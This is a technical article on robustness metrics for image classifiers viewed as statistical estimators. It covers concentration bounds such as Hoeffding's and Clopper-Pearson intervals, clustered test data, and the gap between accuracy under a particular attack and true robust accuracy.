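# Robustness metrics of classifiers as statistical estimators: expectation, variance and concentration bounds

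## What does a robustness score estimate?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Robustness is its ability to keep returning the right label when the input changes slightly, whether because an attacker has altered some pixels or because the camera is noisy. Robustness became a research subject in the 2010s, after computer scientists found that changes too small for a person to notice could make otherwise accurate neural networks mislabel images. Researchers now measure it with robustness metrics, such as the share of test images on which a classifier withstands an attack, the average distance from an image to the nearest mistake, or the chance of failure under random noise. They compute these metrics from a finite set of inputs, then usually treat the result as a property of the classifier. This is statistical estimation,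 much as a pollster uses a thousand interviews to estimate the views of an electorate.

A typical robustness score comes from the public leaderboard for image classifiers described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020). One of its early leaders, a WideResNet-70-16 network, correctly labelled 92.23% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, but only 66.56% when attackers could alter the images slightly. The test set has 10,000 images, so the network labelled 6,656 of them correctly under every recorded attack. If somebody replaced those images with 10,000 more gathered by the same procedure, the count would almost certainly change, even though the network had not. There would be no reason to treat the old count, rather than the new one, as the network's true robustness.

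### The set-up and the vocabulary

We idealise the source of the images as a data distribution D, a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label. The test images and all future images come from D, and a test set is n pairs drawn independently from it. A perturbation δ is whatever an attacker or a noise process adds to x, and the perturbation budget B is the set of perturbations allowed. Usually B is an L_p ball, the set of all δ whose length, as measured by a chosen norm, is at most ε. The leaderboard score above used the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to 8 steps on a 0 to 255 scale, all at the same time. The L2 norm instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

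Suppose a classifier's accuracy over the whole of D is 90%. This is a *population value*, which nobody can observe. An *estimator* is a rule that turns a random sample into a guess at a population value. Here, the rule is to test n images and report the share correct. Its *expectation* is its average over all the test sets that D could have supplied, which here is exactly 90%. *Bias* is the expectation minus the population value. It is zero here, but would be above zero if a team tried ten versions of the classifier on the same images and reported the best score. *Variance* measures how much the estimate scatters from one test set to the next. For population accuracy p and n independent images, it equals p(1 − p)/n, so the standard deviation (its square root) is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 images and 3 points with 100.

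The share correct is a *consistent* estimator, meaning that it approaches the population value as n grows. An unbiased estimator can be inconsistent. A rule that tests only the first image and reports 0% or 100% also has an expectation of 90%, but it gets no closer to that value as the folder grows. *Concentration* bounds limit the probability of a large error at a finite sample size, which consistency alone does not. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for any classifier, accuracy measured on 10,000 independent images falls within 1.4 points of population accuracy with probability at least 95%.

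### The metrics as population values

In the table, P and E are probability and expectation over D, a(x, y) is the altered input that a particular attack returns, and r(x, y) is the radius of robustness.

| Metric | Population value |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | P[ f(x) = y ] |
| Robust accuracy | P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ in B ] |
| Accuracy under attack | P[ f(a(x, y)) = y ] |
| Mean radius | E[ r(x, y) ] |
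| Minimum radius | the smallest r(x, y) among inputs that D can produce |
| Probabilistic robustness | E[ probability, over random δ, that f(x + δ) = y ] |

Robust accuracy averages each input's worst-case result over D. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the corresponding error measure in this form, taking the largest loss within the budget for each input and then averaging over D. The averaging is easy, but finding the worst perturbation exactly within an L_p ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Accuracy under attack therefore has a separate row, because it uses the worst perturbation found instead of the worst one that exists.

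The radius of robustness does not require a fixed ε. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, define it as the largest r such that every perturbation shorter than r leaves the label correct, and set it to zero for misclassified inputs. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then (ignoring ties) the share of inputs with a radius above ε. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε is therefore the mean radius. The minimum radius is stricter than the mean, since a single misclassified input makes it zero.

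Probabilistic robustness averages over noise around each input, then over inputs drawn from D. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) studied the complement of the inner average, the probability of failure when the input comes from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise in an L_p ball around one image. Averaging this local quantity over D gives a score for the classifier. Each noise distribution yields its own population value, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that nobody knows the right distribution in practice. They propose taking the lowest value over a set of admissible distributions.

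Two other kinds of score also estimate population quantities. Certified accuracy is the population share of inputs for which a procedure proves a radius of at least ε. An attack success rate on a language model is the probability that a single attempt, or at least one of several attempts at the same request, obtains the forbidden output.

A robustness metric's name is a less reliable guide to what it estimates than its formula. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, introduced "adversarial frequency", the probability that the nearest label change lies within ε, and "adversarial severity", the average distance to that change *among inputs where it lies within ε*. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) attributes "severity" to them but describes it as the average distance over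 all inputs, which is a different population value. The original version also has a smaller effective sample: if 2% of 10,000 test images fail within ε, the severity estimate uses only those 200. The name "probabilistic robustness" is also unreliable, since Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use it for a pass-or-fail requirement that the network be robust with at least a stated probability over the input distribution.

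Robustness scores also differ in which label they count as correct. Bastani and colleagues compare f(x + δ) with f(x), the classifier's own unperturbed answer, while the table compares it with the true label y. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, argue for using f(x) because robustness should be separate from accuracy. They therefore count a classifier that gives the same answer to every input as maximally robust. On ten equally common classes, that classifier has a robust accuracy of 10% by the table's definition and a stability of 100% by theirs. Both conventions are coherent, but scores that use different conventions can't be meaningfully compared.

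Whichever convention applies, robust accuracy is never above probabilistic robustness as long as the noise stays within the budget. If the classifier labels an input correctly for every δ in B, it does so for a random δ from B with probability 1, so the input adds 1 to both averages. If some δ in B causes an error, the input adds 0 to robust accuracy and between 0 and 1 to probabilistic robustness. Averaging over D preserves the inequality. Wang and colleagues prove this and also show that their lowest-case value lies between the two, and equals robust accuracy when the admissible set includes distributions that put all their weight on a single perturbation.

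The gap can be nearly 100 percentage points. If for every input one perturbation in a thousand causes an error, robust accuracy is 0% and probabilistic robustness is 99.9%. The condition about the budget also matters. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 on each has a typical L2 length of about 1.7, while the leaderboard's L2 budget is 0.5. Practically every draw exceeds the budget, which makes the inequality uninformative.

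### Three sources of error

A reported score can differ from its population value because of which inputs and perturbations were sampled and how well the attack searched.

Every metric depends on which inputs are drawn. For averages such as accuracy, the resulting error is zero in expectation, raises the score about as often as it lowers it, and typically gets smaller as the number of inputs n grows.

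When the metric involves random noise, the score also depends on which perturbations are drawn. Let q be the probability that a given input keeps its correct label, and suppose we test n inputs with m noise draws each. The variance of the score is V/n + W/(nm), where V is the variance of q across inputs and W is the average of q(1 − q). For example, if 80% of inputs withstand all noise and the other 20% fail half the time, probabilistic robustness is 90%. With 1,000 images and one draw each, the standard deviation is 0.95 points. A hundred draws per image reduce it to 0.64, and infinitely many would reduce it only to 0.63. Once m is large, more draws barely reduce the variance, and only more images help. The score is unbiased for any m, because each input's average over its noise draws is an unbiased estimate of its q.

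By contrast, sampling perturbations gives an upward-biased estimate of worst-case accuracy. Suppose an evaluator draws k random perturbations per image and counts the images that the classifier gets right under all k. In the example where one perturbation in a thousand causes an error, the true robust accuracy is 0%, but the expected score is 90% with k = 100 and 37% with k = 1,000. Real attacks search far more effectively, but their error is in the same direction. A failed search makes the classifier look more robust than it is, and no search can make it look less robust. Uesato and colleagues note that an ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimator of the expected loss, while the loss against a particular attack is a downward-biased estimator of the worst-case loss. In terms of accuracy, the resulting attack gap is never negative, and adding test images does not close it.

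Tibo and colleagues postulate this separation. They hold that the definition of robustness should mention only the classifier and the classification problem, and that an attack's success rate is a tool for approximating robustness. This seems right, and it separates the error from sampling inputs from the error in the attack's search. An error bar computed from n alone covers only the sampling error.

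### When the benchmark is the whole population

Some evaluators would say that a robustness score doesn't estimate anything. CIFAR-10's test images are public and fixed, and the network is deterministic, so anyone who repeats the evaluation gets the same number. On this view, the score is an exact description of a classifier on a benchmark. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) takes this position for its own results because each model has one set of weights and the data splits are fixed, and so "there are no error bars to report". The view has merit, because nobody drew CIFAR-10 at random from a distribution that anyone can write down, and treating it as a random sample would require an assumption that nobody can check.

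*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two readings. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to those in it. The publication is about language models, but the distinction applies unchanged to classifiers. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of items, and two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy without differing significantly on generalized accuracy.

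Benchmark accuracy is enough to check that code reproduces a published result, or that a system meets a contract that names the test set. It is also enough when the test set is the whole population, as with a classifier used only on forty known part numbers under fixed lighting.

Fixing the benchmark removes the error from drawing inputs but not the error from searching for attacks. Plain accuracy on 10,000 fixed images is known exactly, and so is accuracy under one attack with one random seed. Robust accuracy on those images remains unknown because nobody can check every perturbation within the budget. For example, the leaderboard's standard suite of attacks, AutoAttack, gave the leading network 66.58%, and an additional attack lowered the figure to 66.56%, a difference of two images.

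Most robustness claims are about future inputs, so supporting them requires generalized accuracy. For example, Croce and colleagues say the goal of their leaderboard is to identify the most successful ideas in training robust models, which concerns more than 10,000 particular photographs.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to redraw the test sets used to measure ordinary accuracy. They used the original image sources and labelling instructions to collect 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell for every model, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. One widely used network fell from 95.9% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10. Chance cannot explain drops this large, since with 10,000 images a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one point either way.

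Recht and colleagues divided the drop in accuracy into an adaptivity gap (years of tuning on the old test set may have inflated its scores), a distribution gap (the new collection may come from a slightly different distribution) and sampling error. If tuning had caused the drop, the later and more heavily tuned models should have lost the most. They lost the least, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed most of the drop to the distribution gap, meaning that the new images were a little harder. This is a mixed result for the fixed-benchmark reading, because the old test sets ranked models well but predicted their accuracy on new photographs poorly, even when those photographs were chosen to resemble the old ones.

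Concentration bounds cover only the sampling error in that division. They hold for new draws from D, but whether D resembles the inputs of interest needs a separate argument. A robustness score also needs an argument that the budget B matches the changes of interest. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so strong that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not transfer well to higher resolutions. If they are right, a larger CIFAR-10 test set would only give a more precise estimate of a score that has little practical use.

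## How close is measured accuracy to true accuracy?

Let X_i be 1 if the classifier labels the i-th test image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Measured accuracy is the average p̂ = (X_1 + … + X_n)/n. Each X_i has expectation p, the population accuracy, so p̂ is an unbiased estimate of p, even if the images are not independent.

The variance formula does need independence. Since X_i² = X_i, the variance of one X_i is p − p² = p(1 − p), and averaging n independent ones divides this by n. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) derives the corresponding mean and standard deviation for the error rate, 1 − p̂. The same arithmetic applies to accuracy under a given attack, where X_i records whether the classifier still answers correctly after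 the attack on image i.

The variance alone is enough to bound the error. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that p̂ differs from p by t or more is at most p(1 − p)/(nt²). Although p is unknown, p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval has a half-width of 2.24 percentage points. At 99.9% confidence the half-width is 15.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. Hoeffding's inequality reduces these half-widths to 1.36 and 1.95 points.

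### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded the chance that a sum of bounded independent variables strays from its mean. For accuracy, the result is

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

The right-hand side depends only on n and t, so an evaluator can compute it without knowing anything about the classifier or the images.

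The proof starts with the upper tail, where p̂ exceeds p by at least t. Let S be the sum of the deviations X_i − p, so that the event is S ≥ nt. For any s > 0, this is the same event as exp(sS) ≥ exp(snt). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative variable reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, so

P( S ≥ nt ) ≤ exp(−snt) · E[ exp(sS) ].

The exponential of the sum S is a product of exponentials, and because the X_i are independent, the expectation of that product is the product of the n expectations E[ exp(s(X_i − p)) ], known as exponential moments.

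Hoeffding's lemma bounds each of these factors by exp(s²/8). To see why, let ψ(s) be the logarithm of one factor. Then ψ(0) = 0, and the slope of ψ at 0 is also zero because the deviation has mean zero. The second derivative of ψ is the variance of X_i under a reweighted distribution. The reweighted variable still lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. Integrating this bound twice from 0 gives ψ(s) ≤ s²/8.

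Multiplying the n factors bounds the upper tail probability by exp(ns²/8 − snt) for every positive s. This bound is smallest at s = 4t, where the exponent is −2nt². The same argument covers the lower tail, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

To turn this into an error bar, set the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable probability of a miss, and solve for t or for n:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) and n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

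At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. The confidence interval's half-width is 13.6 points with 100 images, 4.3 with 1,000 and 1.36 with 10,000. A half-width of 1 point takes 18,445 images, and halving it would take four times as many. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra images than narrowing the interval, because the half-width depends on δ only through a logarithm. With 10,000 images, going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the half-width from 1.36 to 1.63 points.

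For the leaderboard network that labelled 92.23% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, the 95% interval for the true accuracy p runs from 90.9% to 93.6%. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew their own test set and computed an interval the same way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain p.

### Where Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful

The usual alternative to Hoeffding's inequality is the normal approximation, which treats p̂ as normally distributed and uses an interval extending 1.96 estimated standard deviations on either side of it. At 70% accuracy on 10,000 images, the half-width is 0.90 percentage points, compared with 1.36 from Hoeffding's inequality.

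Part of the difference comes from the worst-case variance in Hoeffding's lemma. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's interval amounts to assuming a variance of 1/4, which is correct only for a classifier that is right half the time. The rest comes from bounding the tail with exponentials instead of computing it. Even at 50% accuracy, where the assumed variance is correct, Hoeffding's interval requires 18,445 images for a half-width of 1 percentage point, while the normal approximation requires 9,604. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) notes that nobody improved the 1963 bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted factors that were missing from two of them.

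Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities keep the exponential method but replace the lemma with a bound that uses the actual variance V. Bennett's bound on one tail is exp(−nV·h(t/V)), where h(u) = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) − u. Bernstein's is slightly weaker but simpler, exp(−nt²/(2V + 2t/3)). Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a version that is already solved for the half-width. With δ split between the two tails, it is

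t = √( 2V·ln(2/δ) / n ) + ln(2/δ) / (3n).

Setting V = 1/4 in the first term gives Hoeffding's half-width. For an accurate classifier, V is far smaller than 1/4, so the half-width is smaller too.

Because V is unknown, Maurer and Pontil prove an "empirical Bernstein" bound, which uses the variance measured on the sample but has larger constants. It replaces the second term with 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) for each tail, which is at least seven times as large. *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021) reports tests in which this bound was weaker than Hoeffding's below about 600 observations. However, the sample size needed for it to be tighter than Hoeffding's depends heavily on the variance. At 70% accuracy and 95% confidence, it is about 48 million images.

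The table gives half-widths in percentage points for 10,000 images at 95% confidence, calculated from the formulas. The last column gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate when a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 images.

| Method | 70% accuracy | 99% accuracy | Limit after 0 errors in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 1.36 | 1.36 | 3.9% |
| Bernstein, true variance | 1.26 | 0.28 | 0.8% |
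| Empirical Bernstein | 1.46 | 0.40 | 0.9% |
| Normal approximation | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.3% |

At 70% accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality widens the margin of error by half a point, which rarely matters, but it is too conservative when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a classifier that makes no mistakes in testing needs 299 test images by the exact calculation and 14,979 by Hoeffding's inequality. The normal approximation is too optimistic, because after any error-free test, however short, it gives an upper bound of zero on the error rate.

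### The exact interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids both problems by using the binomial distribution directly. If a classifier makes k errors on n images, the upper limit is the largest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ. At higher rates, so few errors would be too unlikely. When k = 0, this probability is (1 − e)^n for an error rate e, so with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the upper limit is 0.3%. The lower limit is the smallest error rate at which the probability of k or more errors is at least δ. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 for each limit.

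Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argues that evaluators should report this interval as a matter of course. He considers a weather forecaster that always predicts "not rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact interval between 30% and 47%. He also shows how the two are related. Optimising s without the lemma's shortcut gives the Chernoff bound exp(−n·KL(q‖e)), where q is the observed error rate and

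KL(q‖e) = q·ln(q/e) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − e)).

Hoeffding's inequality follows from the Chernoff bound because KL(q‖e) is at least 2(e − q)². With zero errors, KL(0‖e) is −ln(1 − e), so the Chernoff bound equals the exact limit, and Hoeffding's bound is looser only because it replaces KL with 2(e − q)².

Recht and colleagues used Clopper-Pearson intervals for their redrawn test sets. One of their CIFAR-10 networks scored 98.4% on the original images, with a 95% interval from 98.1% to 98.6%. The interval extends further below the estimate than above it, as expected for an accuracy near 100%, and is about a fifth as wide as the interval from Hoeffding's inequality.

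In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval too wide in practice, and prefer either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. Wilson's method still uses the normal approximation, but computes the standard deviation from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂, which requires solving a quadratic equation. It gives a sensible limit after an error-free test.

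The disagreement is partly about what an interval should guarantee. Bowyer and colleagues measure how often an interval contains the true accuracy, averaged over true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, while Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true accuracy. Wilson's interval can fall well below 95% at particular values. If the true error rate is 0.017% and the test has 1,000 images, a single error puts the whole interval above the true rate, so the interval contains that rate only 84% of the time. Those failures make the classifier look worse than it is, which is the safer direction. Still, for a contractual or safety claim about one classifier, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval seems the better default, since it is only slightly wider at n = 10,000 and standard software computes it quickly. Hoeffding's inequality remains useful for planning a test before any data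 exist, and for scores that are not zeros and ones. *STaR-Bets* (2025) attributes the looseness of such closed-form bounds on small samples to the simplicity of their formulas.

### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees can fail badly if their conditions do not hold, and nothing in the reported interval reveals the failure.

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities require bounded scores, such as zeros and ones. Neither gives a guarantee for an unbounded score, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. If scores lie between a and b rather than 0 and 1, Hoeffding's half-width is multiplied by b − a. Scores can also have different ranges. For a sum of n such scores, the general form in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* replaces n in the denominator of the exponent with the sum of the squared ranges.

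Giraudon and colleagues apply this general form to the coordinates of random noise instead of to test images. For a two-class linear classifier and noise whose coordinates are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, they show that the noise causes an error on a given input with probability at most exp(−r²/(2ε²)), where r is the input's L2 radius of robustness. If r is three times ε, the bound is 1.1%. The bound applies to a single input and does not involve a test set.

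The classifier must also be fixed before anyone uses the test data. Langford pictures a learner who commits to a classifier before a verifier draws the test examples. Otherwise, a program that had memorised CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would score 100%, and Hoeffding's formula would put its accuracy above 98.6%, even if it guessed at random on every new image. Milder violations include stopping training when test accuracy peaks and trying many models on one test set. For accuracy under attack, the attack's settings must also be fixed in advance. An evaluator who tunes them on the test images will, on average, report a lower accuracy than the same settings would produce on new images.

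Another condition is that the classifier's future inputs come from the same distribution as the test set. The drops in accuracy on the redrawn test sets show how much this can matter. Recht and colleagues almost exactly reproduced the original ImageNet accuracies by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so the score depended heavily on how people had cleaned the data.

An error bar can allow for a change in distribution if the size of the change can be bounded. If the probability of every event in use is within η of its probability under D, then accuracy in use is within η of p, and the total half-width is t + η. For photographs, nobody knows η, and an evaluator can bound it only in special cases, such as when records show that at most 2% of the inputs come from a new type of camera.

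### Many copies of one image

Langford's model assumes that examples come independently from D, which he calls its "only unverifiable assumption". Robustness tests often violate this assumption by design. Giraudon and colleagues describe corruption benchmarks that imitate rain, fog, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Such tests typically score several altered copies of each image. A blurry photograph of a distant bird is hard to recognise in fog, rain or after compression, so its copies tend to fail together.

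Suppose an evaluator makes k copies of each of n images, the classifier has the same accuracy p on each kind of copy, and any two copies of one image have correlation ρ in whether the classifier gets them right. The average over all nk copies is still unbiased, but its variance is

p(1 − p)/(nk) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The last factor is the *design effect*, a term from survey research. Dividing nk by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would produce the same variance. This is nk if ρ = 0 and n if ρ = 1, since the k copies of each image then count as one.

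For example, 10,000 images with 75 copies each give 750,000 results. If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 38, so the effective sample size is only about 19,700, and more copies could never raise it above n/ρ = 20,000. At 70% accuracy, a normal approximation that ignores the clustering gives a half-width of 0.10 points, while the correct half-width is 0.64 points. Random noise draws behave the same way. In the earlier example where 20% of images fail half the time, ρ is 0.44, which is why a hundred draws per image helped so little.

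Hoeffding's inequality applies to clustered data without an estimate of ρ. Each image's average over its 75 copies lies between 0 and 1, and these averages are independent across images, so the guaranteed half-width is 1.36 points with n = 10,000. Using n = 750,000, as if all the copies were independent, would wrongly give 0.16 points.

The same problem arises in tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data. For every pair of results in the same cluster, the method multiplies their deviations from the mean score. It then sums these products, divides the sum by the square of the number of results, and adds this to the ordinary variance estimate. On real scores from Anthropic's models, the corrected standard errors were between 1.10 and 3.05 times the uncorrected ones. One of the tests,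 MGSM, closely parallels corrupted images because it has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 and an effective sample of roughly 700 instead of 2,500.

Clustered error bars are now routine in some safety evaluations. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), for instance, clusters them by test item because results for the same item are dependent. However, this correction relies on large samples. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered intervals still contained the true value less often than they should when there was little data.

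Dependence can also come from the attack. Results stay independent when an attacker alters each image separately, but not when the attacker computes a single perturbation from the whole test set and adds it to every image, because each result then depends on all the images. Hoeffding's inequality still holds when images are drawn at random without replacement from a finite collection, even though those draws are also dependent. An evaluator who has only enough computing time to attack 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images can therefore pick them at random. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy will be within 4.3 percentage points of what the same attack would give on the full set.

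### Metrics that are not plain averages

Some robustness scores are not averages over images. An evaluator might report accuracy on whichever corruption hurts the classifier most, or the smallest radius in the test set. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to any function g of n independent inputs, provided that replacing the i-th input can never change g by more than a constant c_i:

P( |g − E[g]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp( −2t² / (c_1² + … + c_n²) ).

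For plain accuracy, replacing one image changes the score by at most 1/n. With every c_i equal to 1/n, the formula becomes Hoeffding's inequality.

Replacing one of the n test images changes the accuracy on each corruption by at most 1/n, so it also changes worst-corruption accuracy, the lowest of these, by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, the score on 1,000 images is therefore within 4.3 points of its expectation at 95% confidence. That expectation is below the population value, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has pushed down. Suppose accuracy is truly 70% on each of fifteen corruptions, and the results on any two of them have correlation 0.5. On 1,000 images, the lowest measured accuracy averages about 68.2%, which is 1.8 points too low. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the deviation from this average but not the 1.8-point bias.

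A guarantee about the true worst case has to cover all fifteen accuracies at once. Allotting a fifteenth of δ to each changes ln(2/δ) to ln(30/δ) in Hoeffding's formula, as in Maurer and Pontil's version for a finite set of functions, and raises the half-width from 4.3 to 5.7 points. If every measured accuracy is within 5.7 points of its true value, the lowest measured accuracy is also within 5.7 points of the lowest true one, so this interval accounts for the bias.

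For a ratio, such as the "adversarial severity" of Bastani and colleagues, McDiarmid's constants can be large, because a test set might contain only a few failures, and each would then strongly affect the ratio. It is simpler to treat the failures alone as the sample. In the earlier example with 200 failures, the distances are independent draws from the population of failing inputs and lie between 0 and ε. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 200 gives a half-width of 0.096ε for their average.

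No such fix exists for the minimum radius. Replacing one image can lower it from its largest possible value R to zero, so every c_i equals R and the bound becomes 2·exp(−2t²/(nR²)). With three or more test images, this bound exceeds 1 for every t up to R, and it gets weaker as the test set grows.

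## What does accuracy under attack estimate?

An attack is a program that searches within the perturbation budget for a change to an image that makes the classifier err. If an evaluator fixes the program and its settings in advance, the measured accuracy under attack, Â, is an average of independent zeros and ones, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as it does to plain accuracy. But the inequality only bounds the difference between Â and its expectation A, the population accuracy under this one attack. A can be far above the robust accuracy R.

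Published terminology doesn't clearly distinguish the two. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), "robust accuracy" became a popular name for test-set accuracy under one particular attack with a fixed step size. So when a paper reports robust accuracy, the score is usually an Â.

### Sampling error plus attack gap

The error in reading Â as robust accuracy has two parts:

Â − R = (Â − A) + (A − R).

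Only the first part, the sampling error, shrinks as n grows. The second part, the attack gap, is the probability that an input has a harmful allowed perturbation that the attack misses, because the attack can succeed only where such a perturbation exists. The gap therefore can't be negative.

A larger test set can make the error bar more misleading. If R is 50% and A is 53%, the 95% Hoeffding interval around Â with 1,000 test images is wide enough to contain R about 79% of the time. With 10,000 images, the interval is narrower and contains R only about 0.05% of the time.

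This argument assumes that the attack stays within the budget and that the classifier is deterministic. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a classifier that used random numbers internally and mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attack could resubmit an unaltered image until the classifier mislabelled it, then record a success. At a 5% error rate, 50 tries per image would produce such a success on 92% of images. Evaluators can avoid this by testing each final perturbation again with fresh random numbers.

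Although Â is a biased estimate of R, it does give a valid upper limit. Let R_n be the share of the n test images on which no allowed perturbation works. Nobody can compute R_n for a large network, but it is an average of independent zeros and ones with expectation R, and no attack can push Â below it. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R_n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ Â + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

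At 95% confidence and 10,000 images, the margin is 1.22 points. R_n does not depend on the attack, so the limit holds even if the evaluator tunes the attack on the test images or combines a hundred attacks. Such tuning makes Â an unreliable estimate of A, but each harmful perturbation still proves that its image isn't robust.

### How an attack misses

The most common attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. At each step, PGD computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each pixel, moves the image slightly in a direction that raises the loss, and brings it back within the budget if necessary. PGD may not find the image with the highest loss within the budget.

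Croce and Hein (2020) give an example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying all of a classifier's class scores by a positive constant changes none of its labels, so its robust accuracy stays the same. But it can push the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss to zero. In one CIFAR-10 network, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective. Because the division changed no labels, the whole change in accuracy under attack was a change in the attack gap.

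*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that the same rounding problem arose unintentionally in networks trained on voting data. Croce and Hein had designed a loss to be unaffected by rescaling, and a modified version of it overcame the problem.

Some defences deliberately disrupt the gradient. A "k-winners-take-all" network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so small changes to the input make its loss jump between plateaus, and the gradient describes only the current one. Tramèr and colleagues got around this by averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. Researchers call such failures gradient masking, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that masking can defeat an attack without shrinking the set of harmful perturbations.

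### Random restarts

Many attacks begin at a random point in the budget, and evaluators often run them several times per image. Let s be the probability that one run succeeds on a given image. All k independent runs fail on that image with probability (1 − s)^k, so the expected score is the average of (1 − s)^k over D. Each extra run lowers this average or leaves it unchanged. Among images with s = 0.1, the expected score is 90% after one run and 4% after thirty.

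As k grows, the score approaches the share of inputs with s = 0. These include the truly robust inputs and any others that this attack can't break from any starting point, so restarts may close only part of the gap. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' tests, running PGD three times per image reduced accuracy from 10% to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, then reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to 0%.

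The evaluator must count an image as broken if any run of any attack breaks it. If two attacks each break 40% of images, and no image is broken by both, accuracy under the pair is 20%, while averaging the two accuracies would give 60%. Croce and colleagues list this averaging among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

Random starts also add variance. An image survives the attack with probability q = (1 − s)^k. If the attack is rerun on the same images with new random numbers, the variance of the measured accuracy is the average of q(1 − q), divided by n. When the images are also redrawn, the total variance is A(1 − A)/n. The usual formulas already include the attack's randomness, provided each image gets its own random numbers.

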